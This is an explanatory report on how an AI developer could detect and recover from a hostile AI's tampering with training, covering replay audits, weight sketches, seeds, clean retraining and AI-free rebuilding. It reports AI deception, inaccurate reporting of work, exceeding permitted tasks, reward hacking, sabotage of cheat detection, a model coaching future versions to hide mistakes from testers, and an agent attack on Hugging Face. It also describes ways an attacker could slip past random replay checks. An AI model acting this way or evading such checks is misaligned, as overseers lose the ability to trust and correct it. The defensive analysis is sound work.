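| Share of steps checked | 1 altered step | 10 altered steps | 100 altered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
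| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Practically 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Random checks therefore work well against an attacker who has to interfere often. If she adds one poisoned document to each of 250 steps, checking 1 per cent of the steps has a 92 per cent chance of exposing her. But an Open-1B step processes 1,152 passages, so she could put all 250 documents into a single step and be caught only 1 per cent of the time. The backdoor might fade as training continued, but she could reduce that risk by choosing a step near the end.

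The attacker could also use one step to replace the weights with those of a poisoned model trained elsewhere. Every other step would still replay correctly, because each would start from the weights the run actually had at that point. The replacement would probably change the weights far more than a normal step does, and auditors can look for such jumps by comparing checkpoints, which takes much less computation than replaying. She could avoid a sudden jump by spreading the change over 100 steps, but auditors who replayed 1 per cent of the run would then have a 63 per cent chance of catching her.

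Auditors have to replay all 80,957 training steps to be sure of catching a single altered one. This takes at least as much arithmetic as the original training, but the published checkpoints divide the run into 810 intervals that auditors can replay simultaneously. One H100 would need about 25 hours per interval for most of the run and about 50 at the end, where the steps are twice as large. With 810 H100s, auditors could finish in about two days.

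The organisers have to assign steps to auditors. If volunteers choose steps at random and carry out 80,957 checks, the same as the number of steps, they will leave about 37 per cent of the steps unchecked. Covering every step this way would take about 960,000 checks on average. The organisers also have to allow for dishonest auditors. If a hostile AI controls one auditor in ten, an altered step has a 10 per cent chance of going to a compromised auditor. Assigning three auditors to each step at random reduces the chance that all three are compromised to 0.1 per cent, but triples the number of checks.

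### Random checks during training

Liu and Sharma propose a system that needs less computation, in which the developer's own machines replay some steps during training. For each step, their software records a hash of the batch and short summaries of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step. It then draws a random number that depends on this record, and replays the step if the number falls within a chosen 1 per cent of the range. An attacker therefore has to commit to an altered step before knowing whether the software will check it. The software signs each record, links it to the previous one and can send it straight to an outside server, where an intruder on the developer's network cannot edit it later.

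Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the software first reduces them to a much smaller "sketch". Suppose a row of weights contains 2,000 numbers and the sketch stores one weighted sum of them. An attacker who changes a single weight changes the sum, so she has to change at least one other weight to restore it. If the sketch stores 20 different sums with random multipliers, she has to change at least 21 weights in that row to keep all the sums the same. Changing more weights makes it more likely that a spot check of individual weights will find one she changed.

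For a model with 2.02 billion weights on two H100s, the system increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. Liu and Sharma measured this over 100 million tokens, not a full training run. The overhead is much lower than with Open-1B's approach because the replay happens on the same machine as the training, so the arithmetic only has to be repeatable there. The developer can also keep its ordinary training software.

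In Liu and Sharma's tests on smaller models, checking 1 per cent of steps caught data tampering with near certainty at doses that other researchers had found sufficient for poisoning. But they spread the tampering evenly over the run. As in the table above, an attacker who alters only one step escapes 99 per cent of the time. Liu and Sharma also argue that an attacker who keeps restarting until no altered step gets checked would need 100 full training runs on average. That figure holds only if the attacker alters several hundred steps, because an attacker who alters one step will probably succeed on the first run.

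Their proof gives weaker protection against direct edits to the weights. Only the spot check can expose an edit that leaves both the sketch and the optimizer state unchanged, and it examines just one randomly chosen weight in each replayed step. Such an edit to 1 per cent of the weights would therefore be caught only once in 10,000 attempts. Liu and Sharma tried to make harmful edits that escaped the sketch in a model with 100 million weights, but did not manage it without badly damaging the model's normal behaviour.

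The greatest weakness after an AI-driven compromise is that the attacker may control the machine that runs the checks. Liu and Sharma's proof assumes a cryptographically secure way of showing that the checking program ran correctly. Their practical version relies instead on a program with scrambled code, and assumes that an attacker cannot copy or alter the program's behaviour. No professional has audited it. They asked the AI model Kimi K3 to forge a record, and it failed after eight hours, but a hostile AI might be more capable and have weeks. Open-1B avoids this problem because auditors can replay the training steps on machines that the attacker never touched.

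### Using unrelated hardware as a second compiler

Wheeler used a second, independent compiler to detect a compiler that secretly altered programs. Replaying a training run on unrelated hardware can provide some of the same protection. If an Apple laptop and an NVIDIA GPU compute the same weights for a training step, a hidden fault in NVIDIA's chip is unlikely to have affected the result, because Apple's chip would need the same fault.

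Unlike the compilers in Wheeler's method, the second training system has to produce identical results straight away, so it must follow exactly the same rules for rounding and for the order of addition as the first. Wheeler's two compilers could produce different bits at first because he compared files only after a second round of compiling. Training has no such second stage, since the trained model is not itself a training program.

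Open-1B makes this possible by having every device use RepOps. But if somebody altered RepOps to give wrong results for certain inputs, the laptop and the GPU would give the same wrong results, because both run the same software. To take the place of Wheeler's second compiler, a different team would have to write its own library that follows the same rules. This library could be slow if auditors used it on only a sample of steps, though a sample would probably miss an alteration that affects only a few steps. Gensyn's description of its rules would help such a team, but RepOps is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it follows them.

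The 2025 experiment with cloud providers is closer to Wheeler's idea in one way, because each provider could use different software as well as different hardware. But it can only detect unusual differences, so a provider that made a very small change might stay within the normal variation.

### Poison in the declared data

A successful replay shows only that the developer trained the model as declared, so it does not reveal poison in the declared data. Open-1B's data come from a mix of 332 million documents, mostly web pages, and Gensyn relied mainly on the original collectors' filters. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove a model's biases.

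The replay still limits what a hostile AI can hide. Without it, the AI can edit the weights directly or train the model on examples and then delete them. If auditors replay every step, any poison must be in the data, code or starting weights, where people can look for it. Anyone can regenerate Open-1B's starting weights from its published seed, 42, which also rules out specially prepared random numbers. For the data and code, the company needs copies that the AI could not change. If a dataset matches a copy from before the intrusion and a full replay reproduces the model, the AI did not poison the model, although an outsider could have poisoned the dataset earlier.

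In a full replay, the company does not have to trust the intermediate checkpoints. If the AI replaced one, replaying the interval before it would produce weights that differ from the replacement. If the company replays only some steps, an AI that can rewrite the records after learning which steps the auditors have chosen could move its alteration to a step they will not check. The company therefore has to send the hash of every step to storage outside its network during training, and afterwards choose which steps to check.

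The company cannot make these preparations after an intrusion. If it used ordinary software for the original training, it could accept approximate matches, as in the 2021 method, but it might then miss small changes. If it did not record the order of the data, it cannot repeat the training steps at all.

### Post-training and the largest models

Open-1B's public records cover only pre-training, and Liu and Sharma likewise tested their system on pre-training, with models of up to about two billion weights. Neither project demonstrates replay for a leading commercial model. The developers of such models do not publish their data and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders usually cannot tell what records they keep. DeepSeek-V4's reportedly deterministic training system suggests that at least one large developer could repeat its training steps on the same kind of hardware. To replay the whole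 run, it would also need to have kept the checkpoints and the training data in its original order.

Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation should be no harder to replay than pre-training, since they also use a fixed set of examples. Reinforcement learning is harder to replay because the model produces its own training examples during training. If a company recorded every attempt and its score, a replay could confirm that the weight changes followed from those records, but not that the model wrote the attempts or that the scores were right. If an AI had given high scores to attempts with a subtle flaw, the replay would reproduce the effect of the false scores.

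To check reinforcement learning, auditors would have to regenerate the model's attempts at each task and rerun the tests that scored them. Developers often use separate software to generate the attempts, and it would need to be reproducible too. A sum with a known answer is easy to check again, but if the model used a live website during an attempt, the auditors would need a saved copy of everything the site sent back. A company that can replay its pre-training but not its reinforcement learning could keep the verified base model and repeat the post-training under clean conditions.

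## Retraining from freshly curated data

If no surviving model matches a copy from before the intrusion or passes a full replay, the company can train a new one from random weights. The AI cannot have edited the new model, because the model did not exist when the AI had access. The AI could still influence it through the machines, software, data and random numbers used in training, so the company has to make sure the AI has not tampered with any of these.

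### The order of the work

Each step relies on the ones before it.

| Step | What the company does | What can happen if it skips the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trusted machines | Trains on computers the AI never reached, with new accounts and keys | The AI can undo every later step |
| 2. Checked tooling | Takes software from before the intrusion and compares it with outside copies | Clean data can still produce a backdoored model |
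| 3. Vetted data | Starts from dated archives that somebody kept offline | The model learns planted behaviour |
| 4. Fresh randomness | Draws the seed after fixing the data and code | An attacker can plan around a known seed |
| 5. Training with records | Sends a hash of every step to outside storage | Nobody can verify the run by replaying it |
| 6. Clean post-training | Takes examples and scores from people or simple programs | A suspect model can pass on its dispositions |

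Skipping the first step does the most damage, and does it soonest. If the company reads every line of its training framework but then installs it on a computer that the AI still controls, the AI can alter the framework in memory as soon as it starts running.

Erasing the disks may not remove the AI's access. Mainboards, network cards and disk drives run small programs called firmware, which reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove. The company can buy new machines to retrain a small model. For a run on 10,000 GPUs, it would probably have to rent from a provider where the AI never had credentials, or rewrite the firmware on every machine from the manufacturer's signed copies.

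Once it has checked its tools, the company should try them on a small model. Training 100 million weights on two billion tokens takes one modern GPU an hour or two, and the loss should come close to what other people get with the same set-up. If it doesn't, the cause may well be accidental. Donaghy and colleagues describe two faults in their software that would have alarmed anyone looking for sabotage. In one, the adjustments to the weights began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens, because some 8-bit code was returning zeros for one group of weights. In the other, the adjustments in the model's first block grew past 1,000 after about 2,000 steps, compared with a typical 0.13 in the final run. They found the cause of the second fault by replacing one component at a time until the problem went away. A company that is rebuilding can use the same method, but a short trial would have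 missed the first fault because it appeared so late.

An outside custodian for the data would help. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a national trust that would collect web text and human feedback, license them to AI developers, and check that developers who claimed to use only its data did so. They proposed it to share the profits of AI more widely rather than to protect against break-ins, but it would also hold a copy of the data outside any company's network. The trust would be an attractive target, because an AI that altered its copy could affect every developer who relied on it. Other organisations should therefore keep the hashes of its data.

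### Choosing the seed

A seed that people choose by rolling dice in private is safe from the AI, but outsiders have to take the company's word for it. Public randomness avoids this. The company computes a hash h of its complete list of data files, code and settings, and publishes it. It then waits for a random number r that nobody could have known in advance, such as the result of next week's national lottery, and calculates

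seed = SHA-256(h ‖ r),

where ‖ means writing one after the other. Anyone can repeat the calculation. If the company changes a file afterwards, h no longer matches.

Open-1B's seed, 42, is easy to verify, but an attacker could have guessed it. The seed and the list of files determine the order of the training text, so an attacker who guessed the seed and could add files to the dataset could work out when each planted document would appear. They could then rearrange the files until the planted documents fell near the end of the run, where a backdoor has little time to fade. If the seed came from a future lottery draw instead, the attacker would have to finish the dataset before knowing the order.

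The company should also announce that it will keep the same seed if the run crashes and has to restart. Otherwise someone could keep causing crashes until a convenient seed came up.

### Post-training without suspect models

During the run, the company keeps the records needed to replay it later. Post-training raises a harder problem, because developers now rely on models to write examples and score answers. OpenAI now treats this as a danger even without an intruder. In its safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it warns that a model could alter evaluation code or results or generate unsuitable training data, and that such contributions "may look like ordinary work".

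People can write the examples instead. At 20 minutes each, 50,000 examples take about 16,700 hours, or five months for a team of 20. At $50 an hour, that costs roughly $830,000. For preference optimisation, the new model can produce pairs of answers and people can choose between them. In reinforcement learning, a short program can score any task with a checkable result, such as a sum or code that must pass a set of tests.

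Giving up model graders may also reduce quality somewhat. Chan and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues, who found that model feedback gave a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than human feedback alone.

Suspect graders are easy to overlook because they can be used long before post-training. One of Open-1B's sources, FineWeb-Edu, contains web pages that a classifier scored for educational value. Gensyn kept only the pages that scored at least 3, about a quarter of them. A company that downloads a "clean" dataset therefore has to ask which models were used to select its contents, and when.

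The restriction can be temporary. Once the company has a small clean model it trusts, it can use that model to write examples and grade answers for a larger one. This data will be free of the old AI's influence, though it will carry any faults of the small model.

### What a new run costs

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token: two to run the token through the model and four to work out the adjustments. For a model with N weights trained on D tokens, the total is approximately

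C = 6ND.

The NVIDIA H100, a widely used GPU, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. Training a model with seven billion weights on one trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²² operations, or about 29,000 GPU-hours at this rate. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

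Rental prices vary with the contract and the market, so the table assumes a round $3 per GPU-hour. Readers with a current quote can scale the costs in proportion.

| | 7 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | A run the size of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 4.2 × 10²² | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| GPU-hours | 29,000 | 14 million |
| Time | 12 days on 100 GPUs | 58 days on 10,000 GPUs |
| Cost at $3 per GPU-hour | $88,000 | $42 million |
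| Time with a fivefold reproducibility cost | 61 days | 290 days |
| Cost with a fivefold reproducibility cost | $440,000 | $210 million |

Writing the post-training examples by hand would cost more than nine times as much as the smaller model's ordinary training run, but would hardly affect the larger model's budget.

Open-1B suggests that these figures are too low. The formula gives about 2,700 GPU-hours for its training run, but Gensyn's 48 GPUs ran for 27.8 days, or 32,000 GPU-hours, which is about 12 times as many. Reproducible arithmetic and hashing account for a factor of 6.7. The rest comes from assuming 40 per cent efficiency, when Gensyn's cluster achieved only about 23 per cent even with ordinary software. A larger model on a faster network should be more efficient, but a company shouldn't count on 40 per cent in its first run on unfamiliar machines.

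The table also leaves out staff, storage, failed runs and the computation for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is no longer a large model by commercial standards. A run 25 times the size of GPT-4's would take about 350 million GPU-hours and cost about a billion dollars, or five billion with bitwise reproducibility. At that scale, a company may well decide to make only its small models reproducible and use cheaper random checks for the large one.

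### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the compromise can avoid much of this expense. Suppose the company finishes the 58-day run on 10,000 GPUs and then discovers that an AI broke in on day 45. If it has a checkpoint from day 40 and can show that the file is unchanged, it has to repeat only 18 days of training, which costs about $13 million instead of $42 million. The company still needs clean machines, tools and data for those 18 days.

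The saving depends on knowing the date of the break-in. Each extra day that the company goes back costs 240,000 GPU-hours, or $720,000, so a ten-day safety margin costs $7.2 million. The margin is worth paying for if

p > extra cost / loss from a wrong choice,

where p is the chance that the AI arrived during those ten days. If the only loss from a bad checkpoint were having to do the whole run again, p would have to exceed 17 per cent. But the company may never find out that the checkpoint was bad. If a hidden backdoor could cost it and its customers a billion dollars, the margin pays for itself when p is above 0.7 per cent. Going back further than the evidence strictly requires is therefore usually sensible. If the AI could have arrived before the run began, no checkpoint qualifies and the company is back to clean retraining.

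A checkpoint also keeps everything that was already in the model, including the effects of any poison that outsiders had planted in its web training data and any bad tendencies it had picked up in ordinary training.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide how far back to go when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release because of the model's own conduct, not outside tampering. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report its actions accurately. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

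This was a setback, because the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had done well in this respect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model exceeds its authority when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the authorised target, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards.

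Reports at the time said that OpenAI would keep GPT-6.1's base model and train it further. This preserves pre-training, the most expensive part of the work, and discards the later stages, which is reasonable if the bad conduct came from post-training. Before doing the same after a break-in, a company would have to show that the AI could not have altered the base model or anything that went into it, which it could not do by testing the model's conduct.

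OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Bloomberg doesn't say whether the new model was built on the same base model. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Since poor reporting was also one of GPT-6.1's faults, the new training may have reduced the problem without removing it. If so, the cause could be in the base model or in post-training methods that OpenAI used both times.

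### How capable a clean model would be

Open-1B shows what a small model can learn from four public datasets of web pages, code and mathematics, without any post-training. The table compares it with an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint from before that model's later training stages, on several of the tests that Donaghy and colleagues report.

| Test | Open-1B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions with four options) | 25.9 | 26.9 |
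| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 30.0 | 50.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 48.6 | 67.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | 36.2 | 26.1 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems in words) | 1.5 | 3.3 |

Guessing would score 25 on MMLU, so neither model can sit an exam, and neither can do much arithmetic.

Restricting the data is not the main reason for Open-1B's low scores. OLMo 2's data is public too, but its developers used ten times as much. Open-1B's loss on text outside its training set roughly followed

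L(T) = 3.44 T^(−0.050),

where T is the number of training tokens in billions. If that trend continued, ten times as much data would lower the final loss of 2.58 by about 0.28. The 8-bit arithmetic that Gensyn used to save time raised the loss by about 0.2. So the shortcut cost nearly as much quality as training on a tenth of the data.

Larger documented models do much better. Comma has seven billion weights and was trained only on the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text. It performs about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar computing budgets but were not limited to such text. One version of Comma was trained on one trillion tokens, so it matches the $88,000 model in the cost table almost exactly. Marin is another project that publishes its data and methods, and its developers reported that their eight-billion-weight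 model beat the comparable Llama 3.1 model on 14 of 19 tests. The approach also extends to larger runs. The first Apertus release included a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, which by the formula took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly a third of the estimate for GPT-4.

OLMo 3 is probably the best guide to what full documentation allows. Its reasoning model with 32 billion weights performs nearly as well as Qwen 3, a model of the same size that Alibaba released in spring 2025 without its training data. But fully documented data can still carry other models' influence, and OLMo 3's post-training examples include answers from Qwen and other outside models. A company could use such examples after a compromise if it was confident that the AI had not reached them, but it would also have to trust the models that wrote them.

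Models trained only on old texts give up much more. Ranke-4B, a project led from Zurich, has versions with four billion weights trained on 80 billion tokens. The version with the earliest cutoff uses only text from before 1914. An intruder can't alter the printed originals, but text that old contains no computer programs, so the model is no use for rebuilding software. For most companies, web archives from before 2022 are a better trade-off.

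### The gap to the leading models

Nobody has published a direct measurement of how far a model built under all these restrictions would fall behind, but release dates allow a rough estimate. Comma, which had no reasoning training, matches small models from 2023, so it is at least three years behind the leading models of late 2026. OLMo 3 is close to a mid-sized model from spring 2025, so it is at least a year and a half behind. Both estimates understate the gap because the models used for comparison were not the best of their day. OpenAI reports that its new GPT-6 Astra scores 98 per cent on the research-level problems in the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test, and no fully documented model comes close to that score.

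Synthetic data and reinforcement learning explain only part of the year-and-a-half gap between Comma and OLMo 3. OLMo 3 also has more than four times as many weights and took over ten times as much computation. The effect of the later stages is clearer in arithmetic. OLMo 2 1B scored 3.3 per cent on GSM8K after pre-training, and its developers reported a score above 40 per cent after the next stage, which included mathematics problems written by models. Nearly all the skill on a test like this comes after plain pre-training. General knowledge depends more on the amount of text, as the TriviaQA scores suggest.

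The loss from avoiding suspect models should therefore be largest in mathematics, programming and agentic tasks. Programs can also check results most easily in these areas, so the company can recover some of the loss with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Model-written examples of good judgement or clear explanation will be harder to replace, because only people can grade them.

### If ordinary training produced the hostile AI

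All of this assumes that the danger lies in what the AI planted. If the AI's own aims arose during ordinary training, a company that retrains on clean data with the same methods may get another hostile model.

The Hugging Face intrusion makes this a serious objection. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluations. It calls reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not want, a common problem in training and evaluations.

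Reinforcement learning can strengthen such behaviour even when the data is clean. Suppose a coding model passes 30 per cent of its exercises when it works honestly and 90 per cent when it tampers with the tests. At first it tampers in 10 of every 100 attempts, so the scorer rewards 27 honest attempts and 9 dishonest ones. If training makes the model imitate its rewarded attempts, it will tamper 25 per cent of the time in the next round, 50 per cent in the one after that, and then 75 per cent. Vetting the documents would not have prevented this, because nobody planted the behaviour in them.

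Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes two real examples that OpenAI disclosed. An agent that had to cite a web page for its answer uploaded the answer to the internet and cited that page. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left instructions for its future iterations on how to hide mistakes and unusual behaviour from testers.

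Cheating at a task, as the Hugging Face agents did, falls short of wanting to sabotage one's developers, but an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025 linked cheating to sabotage. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding exercises where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and in a separate test it also tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating in about 12 per cent of attempts, although nobody had trained it to do that. Because the researchers had supplied the documents, the result does not show how often this would happen without them.

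Changing only the seed is unlikely to solve the problem, since Chang and colleagues' small models shared most of their jailbreak vulnerabilities even with different seeds.

A company could make a crude estimate of its risk from its own history. Suppose it has used much the same recipe for four models and one turned hostile. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge of the rate, puts the chance for the next model at

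(1 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 1/3.

The figure is only a starting point, because the four runs are probably not independent and one of the other three models may be hostile without having shown it. But if the data wasn't the cause, cleaning it won't lower the figure.

Clean retraining is useful even if the objection is right. It removes backdoors and loyalties that the old AI planted, possibly with knowledge of the company's tests. If the new model goes wrong by itself, nobody has designed the fault to evade those tests, so ordinary testing has a better chance of finding it. This advantage shrinks as models get better at recognising tests, and thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising them than GPT-6 Astra.

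The company also has to change how it trains the AI, which requires finding out where the old AI's aims came from. If it still has the AI's checkpoints, it can study them on an isolated machine to see when the bad behaviour first appeared. If the model became deceptive only during reinforcement learning, the scoring is probably the cause, and the company can repair the scorers and repeat that stage from a clean base. If the behaviour was already there after pre-training, the company has to change the data or the training method at a much earlier stage. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident covers pre-training, reinforcement learning and auditing, so OpenAI evidently does not assume that a single stage caused the problem.

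Post-training usually costs much less than pre-training, so the company can train several versions from one clean base model and compare how they behave. If the company cannot explain why the old AI turned hostile, it should give the new model no more access to its training systems than it would now give the old one.

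## Rebuilding with and without AI tools

Checking software, vetting data and retraining a model all take skilled labour, and many engineers now use AI for this work. After a compromise, a company may not trust the models its engineers rely on. It could ban those models until it has a clean one, but it should first find out how much the ban would slow the engineers down.

### What going without AI costs

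Companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. Banerjee and Aarne cite the heads of Google and Microsoft, who put it at 25 to 30 per cent of new code before today's coding agents existed. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests (code changes that developers propose for the shared program) as AI-written.

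This company's output suggests that losing AI would slow it by much less than a factor of ten. Its developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise was a company-wide trend, so He and colleagues compared each developer's change after adopting AI with the change among coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. If the developers went back to their old pace, they would lose between a third and a half of their output.

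The share of code written by AI is a misleading measure of how much time AI saves, partly because people would have written much of that code themselves, and partly because writing code is only some of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days without AI, with 30 spent writing code and the rest on design, review and testing. If AI writes all the code in 3 days, the project takes 73 days, so giving up AI adds only 27 days. Some AI-written code is also for what the research organisation METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which nobody would have done without AI because they took too long. Epoch AI likewise points out that engineers without AI would build less, or build differently, instead of reproducing the same code by hand.

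*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the output of more than 100,000 developers at several stages of their work. Those who adopted AI tools wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. They saved 2.8 times as many changes (commits) but published only 1.3 times as many releases, because people still had to review the code and prepare it for launch. Eastwood adds in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the release figure excludes the most autonomous agents, which cannot publish software directly.

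In both studies, developers chose whether to use AI. METR (2026) had developers list their tasks, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. In the second, which began that August, ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Both later results are compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because 30 to 50 per cent of the developers left out some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

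| What the researchers measured | Change with AI | Output lost without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code (Demirer and colleagues) | 17.3 times as many | 94% |
| Commits (Demirer and colleagues) | 2.8 times as many | 64% |
| Pull requests, raw figures (He and colleagues) | 2.09 times as many | 52% |
| Pull requests, main estimate (He and colleagues) | 1.46 times as many | 32% |
| Releases (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.3 times as many | 23% |
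| Time per task, late 2025, earlier participants (METR) | 18% less | 18% |
| Time per task, late 2025, new participants (METR) | 4% less | 4% |
| Time per task, early 2025 (METR) | 19% more | None (a gain of 19%) |

People's own estimates are higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR is cautious about these answers because participants in its first trial had overestimated AI's effect by 40 percentage points. METR (2026) separately analyzed how seven of its own staff used Claude Code and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, which it treats as a soft upper bound.

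The lower figures are probably more accurate for a rebuild. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, AI saves proportionally less time on the tasks people would have done anyway than on the tasks they choose once they have it. After a compromise, the damage largely determines which tasks people do. The age of the code also matters. In a study by He and colleagues, AI raised output by 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from no effect. A company that has to repair ten-year-old systems may therefore lose less by giving up AI than one that rewrites everything from scratch. However, nobody seems to have measured an actual rebuild, and AI might help more with reading logs and comparing files than with writing programs.

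The loss could be larger if engineers have forgotten how to work without AI. One group of researchers cites work suggesting that sustained reliance on AI can erode people's ability to evaluate and debug AI-written code, but they didn't test this themselves. One developer in METR's trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. This shows that some developers dislike working without AI, but not that they have become worse at it. A company could check for a decline in skill before an emergency by having one team work without AI for a few weeks and comparing its output with records of its earlier work.

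### The model Hugging Face chose

After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to read the log of the attackers' actions, which had more than 17,000 entries. Its team first sent the material to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the passwords and keys in the log from leaving the company.

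Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It published no comparison, but the claim is plausible. At one minute per entry, one person would need about 280 hours to read the log, and a team of ten would need three and a half working days. The company later published a fuller timeline of about 17,600 actions, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It credits open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, with deciphering most of the commands the agents had encrypted.

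Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to fight the attack, and according to Fortune (2026) that decision drew more attention than the attack did. Besides the model's nationality, there was reason for caution because Hugging Face had to assume that its copy was genuine. The disclosure identifies the model by its address on Hugging Face's site, whose production systems the agents had just entered, and doesn't mention comparing the weights with an older copy.

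Hugging Face also risked using a model it couldn't trust to investigate the attack. It didn't yet know which model had driven the attack and thought it might have been an open-weight one, so as far as it knew, GLM-5.2 could have been the attacker. The attacker turned out to be OpenAI's models, but GLM-5.2 still had to read a lot of text they had written. An AI that expected such an investigation could have hidden instructions to the investigating model in its commands.

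The choice was still reasonable, because people could check much of the model's output. For example, they could check GLM-5.2's interpretation of an encrypted command by using a short program to decrypt it again with the same key. Omissions were more dangerous, because if the model had left out 20 entries showing an agent changing a model file, nobody would have had a reason to look for them.

Hugging Face limited this danger by rebuilding some of its machines from clean images. On those machines, it no longer mattered much whether the model had classified each file correctly. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, describes the decision on the website of SANS, a security training organisation. He writes that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because the agents had scattered test code that the team couldn't distinguish from real rootkits (programs that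 hide an intruder).

Both Lee and Hugging Face advise companies to choose and test an open-weight model before they need one. It makes sense to store the tested weights offline, with a hash.

### Banning AI, using old models, or using any model

Under a complete ban on AI tools, hidden behaviour in a model can't reach the new systems through its answers. The company also doesn't have to work out which models to trust, or argue with its engineers about exceptions. A ban adds little work for small, critical pieces of software but may add a lot for a large rebuild, because people have to do all the writing and checking. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools reviewed 84 per cent of pull requests by the end, and people reviewed only 68 per cent. Under a ban, such a company would lose much of its capacity to review code as well as write it, and tired people miss flaws too. Engineers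 who hate working without AI might also use it secretly, and then nobody would know which code to check again.

A company could avoid much of the slowdown by using a model whose weights were archived out of the AI's reach before the intrusion. The model doesn't have to be the newest, because the gains that He and colleagues measured came from models released by February 2026. A company without a suitable archive could train a small clean model, but that would take about 12 days and produce a much weaker assistant.

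An archived model can still be affected by earlier poisoning of web data, and the company's own archived models may share the hostile AI's aims if those arose in ordinary training. An old open-weight model from another developer is usually safer, provided the company runs it with software it has checked.

If engineers use AI tools without restrictions, they keep all the speed the tools give them. Most models probably contain nothing harmful, and every precaution takes time that the company could spend on repairs. But an unrestricted model with a secret loyalty could write flaws into the compiler, the data loader and the tests that are supposed to expose it. The poisoned coding agent in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario did its damage through ordinary-looking code.

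Human review offers less protection than it seems to, because it weakens as AI writes more of the code. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while approvals without a comment stayed at about half. Developers later reversed changes at a steady rate, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but a few carefully hidden flaws would hardly have affected that rate.

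### Answers that a small program can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If a suspect model produces such an answer, the company can check it and use it without trusting the model.

The best example is a formal proof, which is a list of logical steps in a precise language. A program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones according to fixed rules. A proof checker's core can be just a few thousand lines of code. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read 5,000 lines in 25 hours.

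Suppose a suspect model writes a program that sorts lists, along with a proof that the output is always in order and contains exactly the same items as the input. If the checker accepts the proof, the program sorts correctly, even if the model was trying to sabotage it.

Tests can't give this assurance, because they cover only the inputs that somebody tries. A login program much like the one Thompson's altered compiler produced might accept both the user's password and one secret 64-bit number. Testers who entered a million random numbers would have about one chance in 18 trillion of hitting the secret one. Nobody could prove that this program accepts only the user's password, because that is false. Without that proof, the company would not use the program, even though it had passed every test.

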